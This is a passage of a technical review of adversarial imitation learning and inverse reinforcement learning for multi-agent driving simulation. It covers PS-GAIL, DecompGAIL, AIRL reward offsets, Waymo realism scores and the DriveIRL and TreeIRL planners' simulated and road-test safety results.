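The policies trained by He et al. got worse as they controlled more cars. Experiments on motorway recordings had shown the same decline as early as 2018. The first remedies made training easier by starting with few cars or short runs. A more recent remedy changes the reward so that a car no longer loses reward for its neighbours' mistakes.

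### Sharing one network and raising the difficulty

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) introduced parameter-sharing GAIL, or PS-GAIL. The researchers used NGSIM, a public dataset with 45 minutes of traffic from each of two Californian motorways. One policy network drives all the controlled cars, and one *critic* scores each car at every step from that car's own observation and action. The critic replaces the discriminator and gives an unbounded score instead of a probability. During training, the researchers added ten controlled cars every 200 rounds, finishing with 100 cars driving for 20 seconds at a time.

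PS-GAIL assumes that all drivers observe and act in the same way, that a driver's reward doesn't depend on what others do at that moment, and that all drivers have the same reward function. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that none of these assumptions holds on real roads. Because of the last one, the method cannot detect that two drivers want different things.

The tests compared GAIL and PS-GAIL as each policy took over more and more cars while the rest followed their recorded paths. The GAIL policy, trained on one car at a time, got worse rapidly as its copies replaced recorded cars, and one car's small errors disturbed the next. PS-GAIL got worse much more slowly, with fewer collisions, less hard braking and less driving off the road.

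These faults remained common, and a second paper, *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2019), reduced them with hand-written penalties. It also showed that if drivers differ, a shared network learns the average of their behaviour. If half the drivers follow one second behind the car ahead and half follow two seconds behind, the network learns a driver who does each half the time, rather than one who always keeps a moderate gap. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a related test with four styles of simulated driver on an oval track. GAIL preserved a driver's style for about ten seconds and then drifted towards the average.

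*Learning from Demonstration in the Wild* (Behbahani, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2018) increased the length of the run instead of the number of cars. The team extracted about 10,000 car trajectories from 850 minutes of traffic-camera video of a roundabout in Purmerend, the Netherlands. Early in ordinary GAIL training, the policy soon ends up in places where no human drives, and the discriminator rejects nearly everything it does there. Their method, *Horizon GAIL*, starts the car from a recorded state and stops the simulation after H steps. H starts at 1 and increases by 1 every 100 rounds. A second network estimates the reward the car would have collected after the cut-off, so that short runs don't teach short-sighted driving.

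With the policy controlling every car at the roundabout, Horizon GAIL matched the recorded speeds and positions better than the other methods and had the fewest collisions. PS-GAIL did poorly. Even behavioural cloning compared well with it, which Behbahani and colleagues attribute to the large amount of data. They also found PS-GAIL's schedule hard to tune, because adding cars too early let the discriminator learn too quickly that those cars weren't real. The comparison covers only one roundabout and uses each method's best round out of 5,000, which if anything favours the unstable methods.

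Both schedules only delay the problem, because by the end of training the discriminator still has to score each car from an observation full of other simulated cars.

### Losing reward for a neighbour's crash

Guo and colleagues, whose diagnosis of GAIL's instability came up in connection with the GPUDrive experiment, describe a scene with three cars. The first drives normally while the second hits the third in front of it. Human recordings contain almost no crashes, so the discriminator recognises the first car's observation as simulated and gives that car a low reward. Guo and colleagues call this *irrelevant interaction misguidance*. To analyse it, they divide the discriminator's signal for car i into four parts:

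Dᵢ = φ₁(i, map) + Σⱼ φ₂(i, j) + φ₃(neighbours, map) + φ₄(i, neighbours, map).

The first part measures how well car i's path fits the road, and the second measures how plausibly the car moves in relation to each neighbour j. The third covers how the neighbours move in relation to the road and to one another. The fourth contains anything that depends on car i, several neighbours and the map together. An ordinary discriminator doesn't compute these parts separately. Since D is a probability, the sum is probably best read as the raw score that the network converts into D.

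Car i has little influence on the third part, which grows fastest as more cars enter the scene. With n neighbours, n pairs include car i and n(n − 1)/2 don't.

| Neighbours | Pairs that include car i | Pairs of neighbours | Share of pairs without car i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 82% |
| 30 | 30 | 435 | 94% |

Many pairs of cars are too far apart to interact, so the number of pairs overstates the problem, but a single badly driven pair can still distort a car's reward. Suppose that driving well raises car i's raw score by 1. With the usual logistic conversion, a raw score of x gives a GAIL reward of log(1 + eˣ), so driving well raises the reward from 0.69 to 1.31 when the neighbours contribute nothing. If a nearby crash lowers the raw score by 5, driving well raises the reward only from 0.007 to 0.018. The crash therefore removes most of car i's reward and nearly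 all of its incentive to drive well while the crash is in view.

### How DecompGAIL calculates a car's reward

Guo and colleagues' method, DecompGAIL, keeps the first two parts of the signal and omits the other two. It starts from SMART, a traffic model that chooses each road user's next short movement from a fixed list.

1. Train SMART by behavioural cloning on the Waymo data. This took 44 hours on eight GPUs.
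2. Let the cloned policy drive all the road users in a scene. For each road user i, a first network estimates the probability Sᵢ that its driving comes from a demonstration, using only its own path and the map.
3. For each neighbour j, a second network estimates the probability Iᵢⱼ that the pair comes from a demonstration, using only the two paths and their relative position.
4. Combine the estimates into a reward, rᵢ = −log(1 − Sᵢ) − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ log(1 − Iᵢⱼ). The weight wᵢⱼ = 10 exp(−dᵢⱼ/2.5) shrinks with the distance dᵢⱼ between the two.
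5. Add a share of the neighbours' rewards, which gives rᵢ + Σⱼ λᵢⱼ rⱼ with λᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ/2.5).
6. Improve the policy with PPO on this total, together with a cloning loss that keeps it close to the recorded driving. Update the two scoring networks as well, then repeat from step 2.

Steps 2 to 6 took another ten hours on the same GPUs. All road users share one policy and one pair of scoring networks, as in PS-GAIL.

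In the three-car crash, the first car's own scores are now unaffected, because neither network sees the other two cars together. The extra term in step 5 brings back a little of the problem. It is meant to stop a car from raising its own reward at its neighbours' expense, for instance by forcing its way into a gap. But a neighbour's reward also falls when that neighbour hits somebody else, and at a distance of 5 metres the first car takes on about 14% of that loss.

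The weights fall steeply with distance. If distances are in metres, which Guo and colleagues don't state for this formula, a neighbour 5 metres away has a weight of 1.35, while one 15 metres away has a weight of 0.025. A car that merges into the middle of a 30-metre gap is about 15 metres from the car behind. Its reward would depend almost entirely on how it follows the road, even though the merge is an interaction with that other car. The weights therefore suit near-collisions much better than yielding at a distance.

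The pair score also does not use the map. Two cars approaching each other three metres apart are in no danger on a road with two lanes, but they may be about to crash in a car park. The network must give both situations the same score if the paths are the same. This may be a disadvantage in the scenes with oncoming traffic where He and colleagues' policies failed.

### What the realism score measures

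Guo and colleagues evaluated DecompGAIL with the realism score from Waymo's benchmark. As *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* explains, a model simulates each scene 32 times for eight seconds, and the score depends on how probable the logged driving is according to those simulations. In a simplified example, if a logged car is travelling at 10 metres per second and half of its simulated versions are close to that speed at the same moment, the logged speed has a likelihood of about one half.

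The 2025 version repeats this for ten features in three groups:

- *Kinematic*: speed and acceleration, both along the path and in turning.
- *Interactive*: distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision.
- *Map-based*: distance to the road edge, leaving the road and running a red light.

*ECoSim* (2026) describes the final step, which averages the likelihoods over time steps and road users and then combines the features with fixed weights. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because real drivers in the same situation choose different speeds. A correct model has to spread its simulations over several speeds, but the log contains only one of them.

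A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee safe or sensible traffic. According to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), the benchmark mainly scores road users that it selects, so a crash between two others may not affect the score. Cornelisse and colleagues found that a version of SMART scored higher than their own self-play policies (0.755 versus 0.725) but collided more often.

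### Stability and the contribution of each part

To test their diagnosis, Guo and colleagues trained PS-GAIL with a discriminator that saw the 5 nearest neighbours, the 10 nearest, or all neighbours within 60 metres. As the number of neighbours grew, the discriminator's average score for simulated driving fell and its scores varied more. DecompGAIL's scores stayed close to 0.5 and varied little, even though it used all neighbours within 60 metres. These results fit the diagnosis, but a discriminator with more inputs can also overfit more easily, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

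The further tests used 880 validation scenes. *Collision likelihood*, the collision part of the realism score, rises as simulated collisions become rarer, but it isn't a collision rate.

| Training after cloning | Realism score | Collision likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7836 | 0.9667 |
| PS-GAIL | 0.7674 | 0.9494 |
| PS-GAIL with the best gradient penalty | 0.7776 | 0.9704 |
| DecompGAIL without the map score | 0.7801 | 0.9794 |
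| DecompGAIL without the pair scores | 0.7772 | 0.9573 |
| DecompGAIL with equally weighted pairs | 0.7819 | 0.9635 |
| DecompGAIL without the neighbours' rewards | 0.7871 | 0.9788 |
| DecompGAIL with equally weighted neighbours' rewards | 0.7882 | 0.9812 |
| Full DecompGAIL | 0.7889 | 0.9837 |

PS-GAIL made the cloned policy worse, and so did DecompGAIL when any one of the map score, the pair scores or the distance weights on the pairs was removed. Adversarial training with a poor discriminator can therefore harm a cloned policy that already drives fairly well.

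In the table, going from PS-GAIL to separate scores with equally weighted pairs adds 0.0145, and the distance weights add another 0.0070. About two thirds of the improvement over PS-GAIL thus comes from separating the scores, and the rest from concentrating on nearby cars. The neighbours' rewards contribute only 0.0018.

A *gradient penalty*, which regularises the discriminator by smoothing its output, helped PS-GAIL but made DecompGAIL slightly worse in all three forms that Guo and colleagues tried. They explain that a near miss and a crash differ by only a few centimetres, and a discriminator with a smooth output is bad at telling them apart.

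Full DecompGAIL improved the cloned policy's realism score by only 0.0053, but it cut the gap between the collision likelihood and a perfect 1 by about half, from 0.0333 to 0.0163. Most of the benefit is probably in rare events, which have little effect on an average over ten features.

None of these figures has an error bar, and Guo and colleagues don't report repeating the training with different random seeds. The large gap between PS-GAIL and DecompGAIL is unlikely to be chance, since PS-GAIL scored lower with every penalty. The difference of 0.0007 between the two ways of weighting the neighbours' rewards could easily be chance. Guo and colleagues also chose DecompGAIL's distance weights by trying 16 combinations for the pairs and 16 more for the neighbours' rewards, but kept the strength of PS-GAIL's gradient penalty fixed. Tuning that strength too might have narrowed the gap.

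### A small lead on the leaderboard

DecompGAIL scored 0.7864 on the test scenes of Waymo's 2025 leaderboard. The next entry, SMART-R1, scored 0.7858, and the SMART model without further training scored 0.7814. DecompGAIL's lead over SMART-R1 is too small to be meaningful. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists SMART-R1 at 0.7855, so two published scores for SMART-R1 differ by half that lead.

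The gain of 0.0050 over plain SMART is more substantial, but other ways of refining SMART improved it nearly as much. For example, the method in *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the realism score itself as the reward and reached 0.7857. DecompGAIL did at least as well with a reward learned from the logs, without training on the score used to evaluate it, which is a better argument for the method than its first-place ranking.

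DecompGAIL did worse on a measure outside the realism score, the average displacement error. This error, the average distance between the logged path and the closest of the 32 simulated ones, was 1.42 metres for DecompGAIL, 1.39 for plain SMART and 1.29 for SMART-R1. Guo and colleagues say their method matches the overall distribution of driving rather than any particular path. Adversarial training may also have made the 32 simulations more alike, which would make it less likely that one of them was close to the logged path.

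Waymo isn't holding a formal contest in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports a score of 0.7865 under the same evaluation protocol for a model trained only by imitation, without a learned or hand-written reward. That score is practically equal to DecompGAIL's, so adversarial training isn't necessary to score this high.

Scores from different years may not be comparable because the scoring formula has changed. The leaderboard on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page uses the 2025 formula, which added red-light violations and changed how time to collision is measured. In *Learning Rollout from Sampling*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) list the small SMART model at 0.7591, apparently under an older formula, while Guo and colleagues list it at 0.7814. That difference is larger than the gap between the first and last of the nine models in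 Guo and colleagues' table.

### Interactions among three or more cars

DecompGAIL avoids the three-car crash problem by never scoring three cars together, but some behaviour only makes sense when a third car is considered. Suppose a car brakes hard because another cuts in ahead of it. The braking looks normal when those two cars are scored as a pair. When the braking car is paired with the one behind it, the car that cut in is left out, so the braking appears to have no cause and the discriminator may penalise a sensible reaction.

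A simulation can match the log exactly for every pair of drivers and still produce unrealistic groups. In an artificial example, three drivers at a junction each go or wait. In the log, either nobody goes or exactly two drivers do, and the four possible outcomes are equally common. In the simulation, either exactly one driver goes or all three do, again with four equally common outcomes. In both, any two drivers go together in a quarter of cases, both wait in a quarter, and each goes while the other waits in a quarter. A score based only on pairs therefore can't detect that all three drivers sometimes go at once in the simulation but never in the log.

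Ignoring groups larger than two in the reward probably does limited damage, because the policy still observes all the cars near it and the cloning loss keeps training it on complete recorded scenes. DecompGAIL also had the best interactive score on the leaderboard. But that score uses the distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision, which mostly concern two road users at a time, so it would miss many of the mistakes that a discriminator limited to pairs would miss. A better test would check the order in which cars go when three or more have to coordinate, such as at a lane closure or a junction without signals.

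### Does DecompGAIL recover an objective?

Guo and colleagues count GAIL as an approach to IRL but note that it doesn't explicitly infer a reward. Like Fu and colleagues, the review *Data-driven Traffic Simulation* (2023) states that GAIL doesn't produce a reward function. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who created PS-GAIL, wrote that their critic's reward may be quite different from the one human drivers optimise.

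A discriminator compares human driving with one particular policy, so the reward for a given manoeuvre depends on which policy is in training. Suppose human drivers pass cyclists with less than a metre to spare in 2% of cases. If a policy does so in a share p of cases, the best discriminator gives a close pass a probability of 0.02/(0.02 + p) of being a human demonstration.

| Policy | Share of close passes | D for a close pass | GAIL reward for a close pass | GAIL reward for a wider pass |
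|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too timid | 0.5% | 0.80 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| Matches the drivers | 2% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Too careless | 10% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.74 |

Each reward corrects the policy's current mistakes, so the rewards differ across the three rows even though the drivers are the same. An analyst who took these rewards for the drivers' objective would conclude from the first row that they enjoy passing close to cyclists, and from the last that they avoid it. Once the policy makes no mistakes, both kinds of pass earn the same reward. A portable objective would have to specify how much drivers dislike a close pass compared with, say, waiting behind the cyclist, and this shouldn't change with the policy in training.

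DecompGAIL's scores near 0.5 therefore indicate that the imitation succeeded, but also that little of the objective is left in them. They still contain some information. In Guo and colleagues' examples, ordinary driving scores about 0.5, but a car that leaves the road gets a very low map score, and two cars that collide get a very low pair score. The discriminator can still detect mistakes that the policy occasionally makes. It is probably much worse at detecting mistakes that the policy never made, which include most of a beginner's mistakes because DecompGAIL starts from a cloned policy.

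Re-training a policy with the two scoring networks would show how much it can learn from their scores. Researchers would have to remove the cloning loss, because otherwise the policy could learn to drive from the recordings and its performance would be wrongly attributed to the reward. Training could start from the cloned policy, to test whether the reward can still correct a competent driver, or from random actions, which would be much harder and would test whether the reward describes good driving in general.

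A frozen discriminator is also easy to exploit. A step with a score of 0.5 earns a reward of 0.69, but one with a score of 0.999 earns 6.9, so the new policy gains most from any behaviour that the networks wrongly score as almost certainly human. In normal adversarial training, the discriminator would soon learn to give that behaviour a lower score. If the new policy drove realistically anyway, the next step would be to train it with the same reward in a city not in the original data. DecompGAIL's adversarial stage took about 80 GPU-hours, and many laboratories could manage a re-training run of similar length.

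## Collision results and road tests: how safe the resulting policies are

Crashes are brief and involve only a few cars, so a policy can closely match recorded traffic on average and still crash far too often. Some designers address this by adding a crash penalty to the reward during training. Others keep the learned reward and add hand-written checks that stop the car from choosing dangerous manoeuvres.

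### How AIRL can reward an early crash

AIRL gives a negative reward for steps that look simulated, and early in training nearly every step does. If a crash ends the run, a car that drives badly can therefore get a higher total reward by crashing early than by driving on.

Suppose D is 0.1 at every step, so the reward is −2.2 per step. Over 50 steps with a discount factor of 0.95, the total is −2.2 × (1 − 0.95^50)/(1 − 0.95) ≈ −41. A car that crashes on its first step gets a higher total, −2.2. Adding 5 to the reward for every step makes driving all 50 steps score higher than crashing on the first.

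| Reward per step | Crash on the first step | Drive for all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward | −2.2 | −41 |
| AIRL reward plus 5 | 2.8 | 52 |

In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) trained a shared policy to drive every vehicle in recorded scenes from the INTERACTION dataset. With the plain AIRL reward, the vehicles left the track immediately. Adding an offset of 5 to the reward at each step fixed this. Averaged over seven training runs, 0.65% of vehicles then collided within ten seconds, compared with 10.61% for behavioural cloning, and 0.23% left the road, compared with 5.88%.

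### Does the offset change the best behaviour?

Konstantinidis and colleagues write that the offset promotes survival "without changing the optimal behavior" as far as the discriminator is concerned. But adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if all runs last equally long, and here a crash ends the run. For a car whose run ends after T steps, an offset of c adds

c + γc + … + γ^(T−1)c = c/(1 − γ) − γ^T · c/(1 − γ).

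The first term is the same for every car. The second is what a car would lose, after discounting, if the simulator deducted c/(1 − γ) from its reward when its run ended. With c = 5 and γ = 0.95, the deduction is 100 before discounting. A car that crashes on the first step loses 95, while one that survives all 50 steps loses only 7.7, so the offset acts as a crash penalty.

An example with invented numbers shows that this penalty can change which behaviour is best. A merging car can push into a small gap or wait for a larger one. Pushing in looks exactly like human driving, so it earns 0 per step, but 5% of attempts end in a crash on the first step. Waiting is safe but slightly unusual, with D = 0.45, so it earns −0.2 per step. Without an offset, pushing in is better because it earns 0 in total, while waiting earns −3.7. With an offset of 5, waiting is better because it earns 88.6, while pushing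 in earns 87.9 on average. The discriminator's scores are the same in both cases.

The claim does hold in one special case, when the recorded drivers never crash and the policy can match them exactly. The policy then already survives every run, so no offset can make it survive longer. A policy that can't match them exactly has to trade realism against survival, and the offset determines how much weight survival gets. Even an exact match may not be optimal if runs can end for other reasons. The simulator in this experiment also removed vehicles at the end of their route. A vehicle that arrives after 30 steps receives 79 from the offset, while one that takes all 50 steps receives 92, so the offset also rewards driving slowly.

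### An offset that adjusts during training

A fixed offset has less effect when the discriminator is better at its job. If simulated steps earn −1 on average, adding 5 makes the average +4. If a stronger discriminator lowers the average to −6, adding 5 leaves it at −1, and crashing early pays again. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, replaced the fixed offset with

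c(n) = r_target − r_mean(n),

where r_mean(n) is the average AIRL reward of the simulated steps in training round n and r_target is the average that the designer wants. With an average of −6 and a target of 9, the offset is 15.

The new policy also observes a scene differently, mainly to save computation. Most driving policies are *agent-centric*: they describe the surroundings afresh from each road user's viewpoint at every step. In a scene with 20 road users and 50 steps, the network may process the same stretch of lane marking 1,000 times. The new model is *instance-centric*: it describes each road user and each piece of road, up to ten metres long, in that object's own coordinates. The network processes a piece of road once and reuses the result for every road user and every later step. To combine information about two objects, it also receives the distance, direction and difference in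 heading between them.

The tests used two sets of drone recordings, INTERACTION and a commercial dataset from DeepScenario with 88,540 trajectories. The policy controlled all road users, including pedestrians and cyclists, for ten seconds along assigned routes. The table shows the percentage of vehicles that collided, averaged over seven training runs. The DeepScenario column includes only collisions with other vehicles.

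| Policy | DeepScenario | INTERACTION | Trained on DeepScenario, tested on INTERACTION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drivers | 0.16% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Behavioural cloning | 14.71% | 13.98% | 19.69% |
| Older AIRL model, fixed offset of 5 | 1.09% | 1.38% | 5.54% |
| Older AIRL model, adaptive offset | 0.67% | 0.70% | 3.24% |
| Instance-centric AIRL model, adaptive offset | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.51% |

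On DeepScenario, the cloned policy collided 39 times as often as the new AIRL policy, yet its final positions were only 9% further from the recorded ones (7.75 metres against 7.09). Position error is therefore a very poor guide to safety. The AIRL policy is still not safe, because at its collision rate of 0.38% per ten seconds, each vehicle would have a collision about every 44 minutes.

The last column gives results for the new policy in places that were not in its training data. Its collision rate stayed low, but its position error was 12.62 metres, compared with 8.34 for the same model trained on INTERACTION, and it left the road more often (1.11% against 0.30%). It avoided crashes more reliably than it imitated the local drivers. The test does not show whether the reward transfers, because nobody used it to train a new policy.

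### How much of the caution comes from the designer

The two rows for the older model differ only in the offset. On INTERACTION, the adaptive offset halved the collision rate but increased the final position error from 8.51 to 9.05 metres. On DeepScenario, it reduced collisions and barely changed the position error. The target average reward was 33 for INTERACTION and 9 for DeepScenario, while a fixed offset of 5 gives an average reward below 5 whenever the discriminator's average is negative. A larger fixed offset might have worked as well, so the comparison doesn't show that the improvement came from adjusting the offset during training.

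Konstantinidis and colleagues chose these targets by trying every odd number from 1 to 39, with five training runs each. Higher targets led to fewer collisions and less driving off the road, with the biggest gains at the low end. Position error fell at first, because a car that has crashed or left the road can't follow the recorded driver, but eventually rose again. On DeepScenario, position error was lowest at a target of 9, and higher targets made the policy safer but less realistic.

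These targets correspond to very different crash penalties. When simulated driving is hard to tell from the recordings, the average AIRL reward is close to 0 and the offset is about equal to the target. With a discount factor of 0.95, the equivalent penalty for ending a run is then 180 on DeepScenario and 660 on INTERACTION. Part of the policies' caution comes from a constant that the designers chose, so analysts can't read it as a human preference. The difference in penalties doesn't show that drivers in one dataset dislike crashing nearly four times as much as those in the other.

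The offset alone wouldn't produce useful traffic either, because a car could earn the full offset by staying still. The offset makes cars more careful, but they need the discriminator to make them drive. Cloning lacks both the offset and practice in the simulator, so the large gap between cloning and AIRL doesn't show how much each of these contributes.

Training the instance-centric model on one A100, a data-centre GPU, took 44 hours on DeepScenario and 50 on INTERACTION. A smaller version with 60,000 parameters took about 25 hours and had collision rates of 0.66% and 0.40%. Cloning took three hours or less. When many scenes ran in parallel, the two agent-centric networks produced at most about 29,000 and 60,000 actions a second, while the instance-centric model reached 93,000 and its smaller version 341,000. These speeds are for the policy network alone, excluding simulation and learning.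 The agent-centric networks ran out of memory beyond 500 parallel scenes, while both instance-centric versions could handle 5,000.

### Penalties for specific faults

An older method, *reward-augmented imitation learning* (Bhattacharyya et al., 2019), makes the designer's contribution easier to see. It adds penalties to the learned score of PS-GAIL. A car loses R if it hits another car or is at least 10 centimetres off the road, and R/2 if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared or harder. If several penalties apply, only the largest counts. In a smoother version, the off-road penalty starts to build up half a metre before the road edge, and the braking penalty at 2 metres per second squared.

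The paper uses an R of 2,000 for the abrupt penalties and 1,000 for the smooth ones, after trying values up to 5,000. The tests replaced 100 cars at a time in motorway scenes from NGSIM. Compared with PS-GAIL, the penalised policies had fewer collisions, less hard braking and less driving off the road. These improvements are unsurprising because the reward penalises exactly those faults. Lane changes, gaps between cars and the distribution of speeds also became more human-like, although no penalty covered them. With fewer crashes, the other cars probably had more normal traffic to respond to. The paper plots results for the best of three trained policies, so the plots don't show how much the training runs varied.

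Bhattacharyya and colleagues state that the relative sizes of the penalties reflect the designer's preferences. One odd consequence is that one second of hard braking incurs the same total penalty as half a second in contact with another car, because the penalties apply every tenth of a second. Penalties can also rule out good human driving. According to the theory behind the method, the policy can converge on the recorded behaviour if the recordings contain none of the penalised actions, but a human driver may have a good reason to take one, such as braking hard when a car cuts in.

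### Why logs without crashes say little about their cost

Designers choose crash penalties by hand partly because recorded driving can't determine them. Suppose a driver can choose from 20 manoeuvres, of which one ends in a crash and the other 19 are equally good. In maximum-entropy IRL, a crash penalty of w gives the crashing manoeuvre a probability of exp(−w)/(19 + exp(−w)). The next table applies this formula to a log of 10,000 such choices that contains no crashes.

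| Crash penalty w | Crashes predicted in 10,000 choices | Probability of seeing none | Expected loss from a 0.1% crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | practically 0 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3% | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 98% | 0.01 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 100% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 100% | 10 |

A penalty of 2 is inconsistent with the log and 5 is unlikely, but 10, 100 and 10,000 fit it equally well. The choice among them can change how a new policy drives. If overtaking carries a 0.1% risk of a crash and saves time worth 1, a policy with a penalty of 100 overtakes and one with a penalty of 10,000 stays behind. More crash-free driving raises the lower limit on the penalty but never sets an upper one. Ordinary choices with a small risk, such as how closely to follow a lorry, provide some information, but only about the penalty multiplied by the driver's estimate of the risk.

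A discriminator doesn't solve this, because it scores how much a step differs from the recordings, not how harmful it is. Logs contain practically no head-on collisions or scrapes at walking pace, but they may also contain no case of a driver reversing to make room for an ambulance. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* points out that, with limited demonstrations, a policy would have to avoid many state-action combinations altogether to match the recorded frequencies exactly. Some of these combinations are missing from the logs because they are dangerous, and others because nobody happened to need them during the recording.

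### Filtering out dangerous manoeuvres

Instead of putting a price on crashes, a designer can remove manoeuvres that seem likely to cause one. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this in DriveIRL, a planner for a single self-driving car. They worked at the self-driving company Motional and described DriveIRL as the first learned planner to use IRL in dense city traffic. It repeats three steps as the car drives:

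1. Generate 50 to 150 candidate trajectories along the route, each with a constant acceleration between −5 and 1.5 metres per second squared.
2. Discard the candidates that fail a safety check.
3. Score the rest with a small neural network and follow the one with the highest score.

The safety check assumes that the self-driving car follows the candidate for one second and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, while all other vehicles brake at 3.5 from the start. The candidate passes if the distance to the vehicle ahead never falls below 1.5 metres. For example, if both vehicles are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the one ahead stops within 32 metres. The self-driving car covers 15 metres in the first second and then needs about 50 more to stop, because the check also limits how abruptly it can start to brake. A candidate that keeps a constant speed therefore passes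 only if the initial gap is at least 35 metres.

The scoring network learns by maximum-entropy IRL. Its inputs include the time to a predicted collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, the speed limit, and the candidate's jerk and sideways acceleration. The demonstrations came from about 556 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, without lane changes. As in the work of Huang and colleagues, training treats the candidate nearest to the driver's actual path as the demonstration. The loss gives less weight to scenes where the network already assigns this candidate a high probability, so that the many easy scenes don't dominate training.

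The nearest candidate isn't always safe, even if the driver was. A candidate with constant acceleration may match the driver's trajectory closely for five seconds and then hit the queue ahead, where the driver braked later and harder. Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore excluded possibly unsafe candidates before choosing the stand-in. Without this step, the average collision measure in simulation rose from 0.001 to 0.036, so much of what the network learned about avoiding crashes depended on a hand-written rule for what counted as a demonstration. Removing the time to collision from the inputs gave a still higher value, 0.055.

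In 3,000 test scenes where the other road users replayed their logged motion, the collision measure was 0.003 without the filter and 0.001 with it. It was 0.005 for a standard car-following formula and 0.161 for driving at constant speed. The filter also reduced tailgating, but it made the ride slightly less comfortable and slightly slower.

On the Las Vegas Strip, DriveIRL drove 8.8 miles by itself without the filter, and the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter it drove 6.9 miles, and the driver took over only where the test rules required it, for example near roadworks. This is far too little driving to show that the filter helped, because even at the unfiltered rate, about one in five runs of 6.9 miles would have no takeovers for undesired behaviour.

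### Searching for better candidates

DriveIRL's filter can leave the network to choose only between different kinds of hard braking. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second cuts in ten metres ahead of a self-driving car at the same speed. Under the rule above, the filter rejects every candidate that brakes at less than about 3 metres per second squared, even if the car that cut in is pulling away.

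Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, replaced the fixed list of candidates with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a planning method best known from programs that play Go. Every half second of the plan, the car can choose one of five values of jerk. Over eight seconds this gives 16 choices in a row and about 150 billion possible sequences, so the program samples only a few:

1. Starting from the present, it follows choices that have earned high rewards so far or that it has rarely tried.
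2. When it reaches a situation it hasn't examined before, it estimates the rest of the plan with the car-following formula.
3. It adds up the rewards and updates the average for each choice along the way.
4. After 400 rounds, it passes 100 promising trajectories to the scoring network.

This takes about 10 milliseconds on a laptop processor. The search uses a hand-written reward with penalties for jerk, strong acceleration, driving above or below the speed limit, small gaps and collisions. The collision penalty grows with the square of the difference in speed. The scoring network, trained on 1,360 hours of human driving, then picks the most human-like of the 100 trajectories. TreeIRL therefore has two rewards, a hand-written one that accounts for most of its safety and a learned one that mainly affects comfort.

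TreeIRL's search looks ahead using predictions of other vehicles' behaviour that don't change with the car's own plan. In the motorway merge, the search therefore could not allow for the vehicle behind slowing down to let the car in. TreeIRL also controls only the car's speed along the centre of the lane, so it can't merge or change lanes.

### Results in simulation and on the road

Tomov and colleagues compared TreeIRL with DriveIRL, with DriveIRL plus its filter, and with the tree search alone, which follows its own best trajectory without a learned score. In 7,051 simulated scenes from Las Vegas, all four had at-fault collisions in about 1% of cases, while a planner trained by cloning collided in 5%. Differences among the four appeared in 134 scenes where another vehicle cut in at close range. The road tests covered 536 miles of Las Vegas streets. The takeover counts in the table were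 calculated from the reported distances and rates.

| Planner | Collisions in difficult cut-ins (simulated) | Comfort score in those scenes | Miles on the road | Safety takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 34% | 0.86 | 64.3 | 45 | 1.4 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 16% | 0.75 | 87.9 | 13 | 6.8 |
| Tree search alone | 31% | 0.84 | 115.8 | 15 | 7.7 |
| TreeIRL | 19% | 0.87 | 268.4 | 15 | 17.9 |

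The filter halved DriveIRL's collisions in the difficult cut-ins and reduced the rate of takeovers on the road by a factor of nearly five. The takeover-free 6.9 miles driven in 2022 were weak evidence of safety, since even the filtered planner needed 13 takeovers in the longer test of 88 miles.

TreeIRL, which adds a learned score to a search that already avoids most crashes, more than doubled the distance between takeovers compared with the search alone. If takeovers occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for TreeIRL is about 11 to 32 miles per takeover, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The test staff reported jerky driving every 13.4 miles with TreeIRL and every 2.8 miles with the search alone, but the car's measurements showed an abrupt tap on the brakes about once a mile with either planner. The learned score may have improved something that the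 brake-tap measure misses, or the staff may have judged TreeIRL more leniently.

TreeIRL was about 12 times better than DriveIRL when all safety takeovers are counted together. Tomov and colleagues describe it as about two orders of magnitude safer, but that is true only of takeovers caused by a failure to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, which DriveIRL needed 25 times and TreeIRL never. TreeIRL also needed no takeovers for cut-ins and four for traffic lights, so 11 of its 15 takeovers fall outside the categories that the paper reports separately.

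The planners had differed much less in simulation. In 717 more detailed simulations of the complete driving software, all four had front collisions in 3% to 5% of runs. Tomov and colleagues attribute the discrepancy partly to safety drivers, who take over when the car's behaviour seems unsafe. When the researchers re-simulated the takeovers, a substantial number did not end in a collision. Log replay may be another reason, because it doesn't capture how a human driver behind the car may respond by braking, overtaking or closing the gap. Small differences in simulated collision rates are therefore weak evidence about which planner will do better on the road.

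### From one learned driver to many

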